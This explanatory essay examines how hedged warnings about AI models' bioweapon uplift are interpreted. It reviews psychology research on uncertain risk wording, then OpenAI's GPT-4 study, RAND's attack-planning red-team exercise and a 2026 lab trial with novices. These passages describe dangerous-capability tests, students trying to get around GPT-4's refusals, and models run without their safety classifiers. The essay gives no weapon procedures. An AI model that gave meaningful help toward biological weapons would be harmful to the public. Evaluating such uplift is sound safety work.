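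The Associated Press also quoted a new statement of uncertainty from Anthropic. The company said its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, it said, "the evidence is no longer certain", and it could not give the same assurance. The subheading above this passage, "Anthropic says it can't claim its models do no harm", was far broader than the company's statement, which covered only help to sophisticated users with dangerous biological research.

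The sentence about older models could mislead a careful reader as well, because it refers to a different threshold from the one Anthropic had been unable to rule out for Opus 4 in May 2025. The 2025 verdict concerned people with basic technical training who wanted to make known weapons, while the 2026 statement concerned sophisticated users doing dangerous research. Somebody who remembered the 2025 verdict and then read that Opus 4 had been well below the threshold might conclude that the original warning was a false alarm.

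## How do people interpret hedged warnings and precautionary measures?

Psychologists have studied hedged warnings for decades, mostly in climate forecasts and in advice about medicines and mobile phones. Their experiments show that people respond to the probability a phrase expresses, the outcome it draws attention to, and what the speaker does about that outcome. These responses may explain some of the headlines about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. But none of the experiments described here tested an AI company's announcement, and some of the results apply to such announcements better than others do.

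### Phrases that point towards or away from an outcome

Two phrases can express a similar probability but leave opposite impressions. "There is a chance of rain" draws attention to the possibility of rain, while "it is doubtful that it will rain" draws attention to the possibility of it staying dry. Psychologists call this directionality.

In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) describes an early demonstration with two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a different group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the first, whose wording expressed less confidence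 but drew attention to the outcome that occurred.

Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun later tested this by asking people to finish sentences such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because...". People gave reasons for a rise. When the sentence began "It is not quite certain", they gave reasons against one. People disagree about what probability such phrases express, but they agree about whether a phrase points toward the outcome or away from it.

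Direction also affects the advice people give. Teigen and Brun told participants about a migraine patient who was considering a new treatment. Nearly all participants advised her to try it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

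*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people on the terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses for improbable outcomes. In the first, 301 British residents read forecasts containing one of four phrases. They estimated the probability, chose a reason that fitted the forecast, judged whether a scientist who used the phrase agreed with colleagues, and picked a sea level rise that the phrase would suit.

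| Phrase | Average probability people gave | Chose a reason against the outcome | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | Picked a value outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

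The four phrases conveyed about the same probability, but "unlikely" made people think of reasons the event would not happen and suggested that scientists disagreed about it.

The effect of direction on how worried people are is less clear. In the fifth experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection about warming of 3°C. "A small probability" drew their attention to the warming and "unlikely" drew it away, but the two groups were about equally concerned. In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, the positive wording of a temperature projection did raise concern.

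An earlier experiment found an effect on decisions. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, asked 55 people to play a landslide expert who reads a forecast and decides whether to evacuate an area. Each player made 48 decisions. Players earned 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. If they did not evacuate, they lost 50 points if the landslide came and none if it did not. Evacuating was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a landslide was above about 7%.

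Players evacuated more often when the forecast used positive wording, such as "a small probability", than when it used the negative wording "unlikely". With the positive wording, failures to evacuate fell from 11% of decisions to 6%, but needless evacuations rose from 17% to 31%. Players made more mistakes with the positive wording but still scored more points, because the penalty for failing to evacuate was ten times the penalty for evacuating needlessly. With different penalties, the negative wording could have led to higher scores.

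A lawmaker or developer deciding whether to put safeguards in place faces a similar choice, and might react to wording as these players did. Most newspaper readers have no such decision to make, so the results on attention are more relevant to them than the results on evacuation.

### What people hear in "can"

Lists of probability words usually omit "can", but people rely on it when they talk about risk. When Teigen and his colleagues asked people why activities such as mountain climbing were risky, the participants always mentioned how bad the consequences were but mentioned probability or frequency in fewer than about 15% of cases. Instead they said things like "you can fall and be killed".

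Speakers tend to use "can" and "possible" for the most extreme outcome. Teigen told a class of students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When he asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", 80% wrote $1,000. He then asked what it was "almost impossible" to win, and they wrote $1,000 again.

In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova told people about laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People called the low values "certain" and used "possible" for high or maximum values that a battery was unlikely to reach. Teigen reports that people also chose such high values to complete sentences containing "can."

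*Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) found that predictions of what can happen are extreme, but that people believe them to be probable. Listeners do not seem to correct for this extremeness, so a speaker who means "this is the most that might happen" can leave them thinking that it probably will.

Hedged wording may suggest a higher likelihood when the outcome is bad. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, reports five experiments in which people estimated how often the advertised effects of products such as cosmetics and drugs would occur. People estimated that harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits. They may have been allowing for a company's incentive to exaggerate benefits and to mention side effects only when it must. If so, readers might also assume that an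 AI company's warning about its own product probably understates the problem. Readers who regard such warnings as marketing would instead assume that they exaggerate it.

The research on "can" probably applies directly to AI announcements, because developers use such words to define their thresholds. OpenAI's High category covers models that "could" help a novice create severe harm. That harm is the worst outcome in the category, much as $1,000 was the largest prize in the lottery, but a reader may think it is what the model typically does.

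Unlike Teigen's students, who knew that somebody would win the $1,000, a developer with an unresolved verdict does not know whether its model can provide such help at all. "The model could help a novice make a weapon" may mean that the model has this ability and somebody might use it, or that the model might have the ability. The developer means the second, but the experiments on "can" do not show which meaning readers choose.

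### Probability words with official definitions

The IPCC tries to prevent misunderstandings by defining its probability terms numerically. According to the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma, "very likely" means a probability of more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. The definitions usually appear in a separate appendix.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries how they interpreted sentences from the panel's reports. Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, reports that only a small minority read "very likely" as the panel intended, and that the vast majority took it to mean about 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of interpretations across all the terms were correct. People tended to underestimate high probabilities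 and overestimate low ones.

Some participants saw the numbers in the sentence next to the words. This raised the share of correct interpretations to 40%, so most were still wrong. The numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, where they doubled the share.

"Cannot rule out" has no official range, so readers' interpretations can't be checked against a correct number. Their tendency to choose numbers near the middle could still mislead them. For the two hypothetical models described earlier, at 10% and 90%, a reader who takes the phrase to mean "perhaps fifty-fifty" overestimates the danger of the first and underestimates that of the second. A developer could prevent some of these errors by publishing its estimate, if it has one.

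### Two negatives in one phrase

A reader of "we cannot rule out that the model helps novices" has to process two negatives. Anyone who cancels them out will conclude that the model helps novices, when the developer has said only that this remains possible.

In 2016, Alan Barnes, who studied the language of intelligence assessments, listed "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too vague to be useful. In one older study, people translated even "not certain", which has only a single negative, into probabilities from 5% to 70%.

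Experiments on single negatives have had mixed results. In a 2020 article, Juanchich and colleagues asked 196 Americans and 198 British students to put numbers on climate forecasts. Participants interpreted the negative terms about as well as the positive ones, even though the researchers describe negations as notoriously difficult to process. Among the Americans, 82% of estimates for "unlikely" fell within the panel's range, compared with 86% for "a small probability". For the British students, the figures were 67% and 66%. Participants could click a button to see the definitions, which newspaper readers cannot do. The experiment did not include any phrase with two negatives.

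Directionality offers another way to predict how people will read "cannot rule out". In the sentence-completion test, the natural ending to "we cannot rule out that the model helps novices, because..." is a reason to suspect that it does, such as a high test score. The phrase therefore probably draws attention to the danger, despite its two negatives. OpenAI said of ChatGPT Agent that it did not have definitive evidence of such help. That wording probably draws attention away from the danger, since the natural ending is a weakness in the evidence.

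The choice of phrase cannot fully explain how alarming the coverage was. If it could, Anthropic's wording should have produced the more alarming stories, but the stories that most clearly treated a hedged warning as confirmation were about ChatGPT Agent. Those stories also reported a decision to treat the model as High capability, and a decision can influence readers more than the sentence that qualifies it.

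### Precautions as a warning sign

When an authority announces a precaution, people may feel reassured that somebody is looking after their safety, or they may infer that there is a danger to guard against. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested both possibilities with texts about "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts.

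In the first experiment, 246 people at the University of Innsbruck, with a median age of 24, read one of eight short texts. Every text mentioned a debate about the risks and said that an international commission considered existing limits adequate to protect the public. Some texts also described one of three precautions: advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible, demands by local communities to keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or a tenfold tightening of Switzerland's limits in areas where people spend long periods. Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog on a scale from 1 to 7.

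People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not. The overall effect was statistically significant (p = 0.009), and the three precautions produced similar ratings. The groups had rated other risks, such as smoking and nuclear power, similarly before reading the texts, so the texts probably caused the difference.

Wiedemann and Schütz also varied whether the text mentioned scientific uncertainty. Half the participants read an extra sentence saying that some scientists argued it was substantially uncertain whether current protection was sufficient. The added sentence had no detectable effect on how threatened people felt, or even on how good they thought the science was. This was odd, since scientific uncertainty is the reason for taking a precaution.

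This result is too weak to show that readers notice ChatGPT Agent's safeguards and ignore the caveat. Wiedemann and Schütz suspected that their sentence was not strong enough. It also raised doubts about whether people were safe, whereas OpenAI's caveat raised doubts about whether the model was dangerous.

The second experiment, with 84 participants, used a different precaution, a demand by local authorities that residents have a say in where masts go. This precaution failed to reassure people. Those who read about it had less trust that public health was protected (p = 0.021). They also felt slightly more threatened, but that difference was not significant.

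Later studies mostly found a small effect in the same direction. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) combined the experiments on precautionary advice about wireless technology. Advice raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations and of masts by 0.18. The increase for electromagnetic fields in general was 0.15, which was not statistically significant. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who read the advice would see a greater risk than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the advice made no difference.

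The combined result draws on more than small Austrian samples. It includes *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013), which had 3,902 participants in nine countries, though all were students.

Two other findings weaken the case. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018), led by the same researcher under another spelling of his name, describes a study in which people saw more risk after reading a brochure about the fields, whether or not it recommended precautions. Raising the subject may have been enough to make them see more risk. The paper also cites a study of the general population in Australia that found only weak signs of an effect, so students may react more strongly than other people.

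Some people do find precautions reassuring. Böhmert describes a survey about the British health department's 2000 leaflets on mobile phones. For each precaution, 40% to 50% of respondents said it made them see more risk, and 20% to 30% said it made them see less. An average effect close to zero can therefore mask both increases and decreases in perceived risk.

Precautions may alarm people because a text that calls exposure limits safe and then recommends extra protection seems to contradict itself. Readers can resolve the contradiction by no longer believing that the limits are safe. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, who discuss this explanation, tried to fix the problem in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (2016) by rewriting the advice. Telling readers that the advice was for people who were concerned made no difference to perceived risk. Explaining why the measures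 worked led people to see a greater risk in going without them, which is a sensible inference because skipping a measure matters more if it greatly reduces exposure.

The practical consequences of precautionary advice seem limited. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues sat 137 people in front of a fake Wi-Fi device after giving some of them precautionary advice. Those who had read the advice reported no more symptoms than the others. Böhmert also found that the advice did not make people more anxious, and concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have further effects. The advice can still influence behaviour as intended. In an experiment by Cousin and Siegrist that he reviews, 54% of people who read a booklet with precautionary recommendations were inclined to change how they used their phones, compared with 35% of those who read the same booklet without them.

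An AI company's safeguards could well raise readers' sense of threat in the same way. The closest match in the phone experiments is the text about Switzerland, which also described an institution tightening protection without asking readers to do anything. That text significantly raised the sense of threat. It is harder to predict how large the effect would be for AI safeguards. The phone texts paired the precaution with a statement that people were already safe, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI said that they did not know whether the protections were necessary. If the contradiction between precaution and reassurance alarms readers, the companies' announcements should alarm them less. But most people use mobile phones every day without harm and have no similar experience of AI-assisted weapons to weigh against a warning, so the announcements could also alarm them more.

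A precautionary designation gives some information about the model, so it is reasonable to become a little more worried after one. Reading it as confirmation of harm goes much further, and the phone experiments do not show people doing that. They measured how threatened people felt or how much risk they saw, but not whether they thought science had established the harm.

### "Possibly carcinogenic"

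The closest parallel to an unresolved verdict is the classification used by the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which sorts substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer in humans. *Mind the uncertainties*, a Swedish study of how the public perceives uncertain cancer risks, lists Group 1 for strong evidence, Group 2A for "probably carcinogenic" and Group 2B for "possibly carcinogenic". Below these are a group for insufficient evidence and one for agents that are probably not carcinogenic.

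The groups do not indicate how large a risk is. Suppose one chemical certainly causes one extra cancer per million people, while another might cause one per hundred, but the studies disagree. The first belongs in Group 1 and the second might be in Group 2B, although the second could be 10,000 times as dangerous.

In May 2011, IARC put the fields from mobile phones in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", which also included coffee at the time. *International and National Expert Group Evaluations*, a review of official assessments, summarises the findings of IARC's 30 experts. Studies of people showed no increased risk of two kinds of brain tumour with mobile phone use in general. They did show an increased risk of one of them, glioma, among those with the most hours of use. The evidence from animals was limited, and the evidence for a biological mechanism was weak. *Exposure Knowledge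 and Perception of Wireless Communication Technologies*, a study of what people know about phone radiation, observes that the label "sounds dramatic" but is only a weak indication.

*WHO says mobiles cause cancer?*, an article in the trade publication Fierce Wireless, resembled some outlets' later coverage of AI companies. Its headline raised the alarming interpretation, but the article explained that there was no solid proof, only enough evidence to justify more research on heavy users. It also reported that IARC's director had recommended practical ways to reduce exposure, such as texting or using a hands-free device. Readers received an uncertain verdict and a precaution together, as they did with Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent.

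In an online survey published in 2014, Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi tested how people understood the announcement. Most participants misunderstood both the probability that phones cause cancer and the size of the possible increase in risk, and they greatly overestimated the possible risk. Böhmert reports that people who already believed phones were risky took "possibly" to mean a higher probability than others did. If people interpret AI findings the same way, those who already fear the technology will read "cannot rule out" as a stronger warning than those who do not.

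IARC gave the same label to the sweetener aspartame in July 2023. Reuters had reported the coming decision two weeks earlier, so the word "carcinogen" was in the news before any official verdict on how much aspartame was safe to consume. A separate expert committee on food additives announced that verdict together with IARC's, leaving the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The WHO calculated that a 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed it. Journalists who waited could report both how strong the evidence was and how much a person would have to consume to exceed the limit.

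AI developers don't give journalists a measure as simple as how many cans of diet soda a person can safely drink. A developer's threshold depends on how much the model helps, since the help must be "significant" or "meaningful", and the uncertainty is about whether the model gives that much. Category names such as "High capability" and "ASL-3" make confusion more likely because, unlike "possibly carcinogenic", they don't express any doubt. A headline writer who uses the official name has to add the doubt.

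IARC's label also gives readers more information about the evidence than "cannot rule out" does. It ranks below "probably carcinogenic" on a published scale, so a reader who looks it up learns that the evidence is fairly weak. "Cannot rule out" findings about AI models have no such scale. A reader who learned from phones and aspartame to dismiss official uncertainty would be about right if a model had a 10% chance of being over the threshold, but badly wrong if the chance were 90%.

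## When have inconclusive studies of AI and bioweapons been reported as reassurance?

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a hedged negative as an all-clear. A hedged negative is a finding of little or no uplift, published with stated limits on what it proves. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, and OpenAI each published one in January 2024, less than a week apart. RAND compared attack plans that teams had written with and without a chatbot. OpenAI compared people's answers to research questions about biological threats. Both reported a null result, meaning the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

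A null result can mean that the model made no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. Both of these studies were small, and both organisations admitted it. Some reporters, and RAND in its own publicity, still presented the findings as good news about AI. A much larger laboratory trial, published in 2026, also turned out to be too small to answer its main question.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

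OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Fifty were biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use both the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The others had only the internet, which made four groups of 25.

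Each participant attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from initial idea to release. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. A virologist scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the person had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. The accuracy score reflected how many key steps an answer included. OpenAI also measured how complete and innovative the answers were, how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

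The experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version, and those who used it spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' results are a better guide to what the model could do, because the students' results partly reflect its safeguards.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy, and students 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though OpenAI suspected that people with the model simply wrote more. GPT-4 did not save time or produce more inventive answers. On two of the five tasks, it brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons.

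In its summary of this result, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. In the discussion, it wrote that the unrestricted model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". The two statements are compatible, but a news story that quoted only the first would be more reassuring than one that quoted only the second.

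### From "mild uplift" to "slight risk"

Bloomberg's story opened by saying that early tests by OpenAI had found that its model poses "at most" a slight risk of helping anyone make a biological threat. "Early tests" was a fair hedge. But OpenAI had measured an uplift in the accuracy of written answers, and Bloomberg reported this as a risk of helping people create threats. The study did not test whether anyone could make one. OpenAI also wrote that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so nobody could convert the 0.88-point uplift into a level of risk.

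The more serious problem was OpenAI's phrase "at most", which sets an upper limit on the effect. A study can support such a limit only by showing that larger effects are unlikely, usually with a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A non-significant test shows only that this range includes zero, not where it ends. OpenAI acknowledged in its list of limitations that the study could detect "only very large effect sizes", so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

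Even a critic of the two studies made their findings sound more conclusive than they were. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that neither study was conclusive and that both organisations might have overstated their results, since they had tested planning and access to information rather than the making of a weapon. But Walsh also wrote that both had concluded a chatbot "did not give users an edge" in developing plans for misuse, when OpenAI had concluded that it might give experts an edge.

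### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI's null result depended on a statistical adjustment. If GPT-4 had no effect and OpenAI ran 50 tests at the 5% level, two or three would probably come out significant by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 50 tests would have to be significant at the 0.1% level. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only measure it tested.

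Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who search through many relationships without a clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious one, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have tested that hypothesis, and by OpenAI's account the result would have been statistically significant. Marcus thought the mistake was probably unintentional, but he said the results should leave readers "more worried than comforted".

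Correcting for multiple comparisons is most justified for the individual tasks. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, and without the correction it could have reported a chance result as evidence that GPT-4 helps with one stage of making a weapon.

One of Marcus's own examples was that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on the formulation task, compared with one of 25 without it. This fourfold difference is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped, because only five experts reached that score. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five would still have been in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus had also picked out this task after seeing the results.

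The experts with GPT-4 also did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Coin tosses are independent, but the same people did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few abler experts, it would tend to do better on all five.

Marcus has the better argument on the main question, whether GPT-4 helps overall, because a single test of total accuracy matches that question. OpenAI partly agreed, noting that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in safety testing a missed danger could do much more harm. Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with one preregistered test, which would avoid the dispute.

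Others omitted some of these details when they described the argument. Walsh wrote that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant", but OpenAI's footnote applied only to total accuracy. A statistically significant gain in accuracy on these written exercises would have shown that GPT-4 helps people find information about biological threats, but not that it helps enough to matter.

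### What 25 people per group could detect

The correction matters less than the size of the groups. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for improvement, the smallest effect that a study with *n* people per group can detect with 80% power is approximately

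(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. The first number comes from the 5% level and the second from the 80% power. With 25 people per group, the answer is 0.70. If the true effect were that large, a randomly chosen person with GPT-4 would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 69% of the time.

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the first number. There would be ten tests for accuracy on each task among experts and students, or 50 for all five outcomes.

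| Number of tests corrected for | Level each test must meet | Smallest effect with 80% power | How often a person with GPT-4 would outscore one without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 5% | 0.7 standard deviations | 69% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 78% |

These figures are slightly too low, because the formula ignores a small adjustment for groups of this size.

The study would usually miss smaller effects. If GPT-4 raised scores by 0.35 standard deviations, half the detectable amount, an uncorrected test with 25 people per group would detect the effect only about a third of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, OpenAI would have needed about 100 people in each group, or 400 in all. OpenAI kept the study small partly because every participant would learn something about making biological threats.

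This is why the result could not justify saying there was no danger. The study would probably have detected an enormous effect, so its null result is some evidence against one. But it is very weak evidence against a moderate effect, and the scores tended towards uplift.

### RAND's result and its summaries

RAND's first publication on the subject had been more alarming. In October 2023, RAND wrote in its newsletter that language models could produce "concerning outputs" that might help someone plan a biological attack. It added that it remained to be seen whether this was a new threat beyond the harmful information already online. According to the news site DailyAI, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the report oversimplified what it takes to make a bioweapon. He wrote that a chatbot might save a little time over a search engine, but asked whether its user would know how to do the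 hard laboratory work.

The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), made the missing comparison between planning with a chatbot and planning with only the internet. Teams of three played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Accounts of the study differ on whether there were 12 teams or 15. The main comparison used 12 teams, three per scenario, of which one had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Three more teams with different skills, all with chatbots, brought the total to 15.

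Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The eight teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the four without averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The 12 scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the study did not rule out a modest benefit.

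Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the teams may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the study's design may have kept them from producing good plans. Either problem, they wrote, could lead to a null result whether or not the chatbots posed a threat. One of the two chatbots was also tested with its safeguards on and refused many detailed questions, so the teams using it went back to the internet.

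RAND had evidence beyond the p-value. No team produced a satisfactory plan, with or without a chatbot, and the troubling answers in the chat logs mostly repeated what was already online. The best of the 15 plans came from a team experienced with language models, but RAND attributed the biological part of the team's success to careful reading of scientific papers. These observations support a cautious conclusion that the chatbots of summer 2023 did not help much with planning, but RAND said it had not measured how far they were from being useful.

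RAND then issued a press release about this result titled "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". Its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), made a stronger claim.

| Where the wording appeared | What it said about the models | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Results section of the report | Plans with and without them were "statistically indistinguishable" | The study found no clear difference |
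| RAND's abstract | They "did not measurably change the risk" | The study detected no change in the risk |
| Title of the press release | AI "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk" | Any increase is too small to matter |
| RAND's newsletter | The results suggest that they "do not increase the operational risk" | There is probably no increase |

"Measurably" and "meaningfully" mean different things. A study that finds no measurable change may simply not be sensitive enough to detect one, just as a bathroom scale doesn't register a letter picked up by the person standing on it. "No meaningful change" means that any change was too small to matter. RAND could justify that claim only if its study was sensitive enough to detect any change that mattered, and with 12 teams, it wasn't. Even "measurably" went a little too far, since RAND had measured the quality of plans and not the risk of an attack.

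DailyAI based its account on the stronger wording. It reported that current models do not meaningfully increase the risk, and put the result under the subheading "We're OK for now". Shortly after noting that RAND had not named the models it tested, it also said ChatGPT would not tell readers anything they couldn't already find on Google. It said the study had "confirmed" LeCun's assessment, but LeCun's main point was about laboratory work, and RAND had tested only planning.

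DailyAI quoted Mouton's warning that future models might be able to help, and ended by calling it dangerous to dismiss the risk from more advanced AI. RAND's newsletter noted that research should continue as the technology develops. Neither mentioned how few teams took part in the study. Readers therefore learned that the result might change with better models, but were given no reason to doubt it for the models of the time.

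Specialists also repeated the stronger version. Six days after RAND's newsletter, OpenAI wrote in its own study that RAND had concluded that language models "do not increase information access at this time". Marcus called RAND's work "a RAND study claiming no effect" while warning readers not to treat a null result as proof of no effect.

### RAND's later publications

On the last day of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title appears to contradict the press release. Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long conversations with three 2024 models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a test case they consider relevant to other viruses.

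Brent and McKelvey also criticise the assumption in many safety assessments that a novice would lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. They argue that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. They warn that flawed assessments may create "a false sense of security".

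The two studies asked different questions, so they do not strongly support the conclusion that RAND changed its mind or that AI became dangerous between 2023 and 2025. Mouton and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not. Brent and McKelvey checked whether the models' instructions were correct, without a comparison group and without asking novices to follow them. Correct instructions are necessary for uplift, but some of the same information may be available elsewhere, and a novice may still fail to follow the instructions successfully. Conversations with a model therefore cannot establish the "increase" in Brent and McKelvey's title, much as a study of 12 teams could not establish the earlier "does not meaningfully increase".

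By August 2026, RAND had moved on to recommending what governments and companies should do. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covered a RAND report that proposes nine ways to reduce the risk of people using AI to design and release a biological weapon. Axios described the threat as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Brent and McKelvey left open whether novices can carry out what a model tells them. Testing that requires a laboratory, and earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a far larger one, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

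Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

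Three of the five tasks were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. For safety, the trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main outcome, which Active Site had registered before the trial, was whether a participant completed all three.

| Task | Completed with AI and the internet | Completed with the internet only |
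|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

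Active Site had tried to make its trial large enough to avoid an inconclusive result. It assumed beforehand that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks proved much harder than it had assumed. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, with the 6.6% success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

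Other parts of the data suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI were more likely to reach almost every intermediate step, and those who succeeded in growing cells did so about six days earlier on average than the internet group. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed the cell task, compared with 63% of the internet group (p = 0.025). That difference is significant on its own, but not under the kind of correction OpenAI had used, which for four tasks would require a p-value below 0.0125 on each test.

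Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI improved performance. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered beforehand. They concluded that the AI models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

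Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, handled the null result much better than RAND's press release had. Its title was a question, and its subheading reported both the lack of statistical significance and the signs of improvement. It said that its confidence intervals were wide and that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. It claimed only "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That is reasonable if "large" means something like a fivefold increase, but a doubling could also matter for weapons, and the trial could not exclude one.

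### How specialists read the laboratory trial

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), reported that the result surprised most of the experts and experienced forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The trial gave much better evidence about how many novices would succeed than about how much AI helped them, so this was not necessarily the same mistake that readers of the 2024 studies had made.

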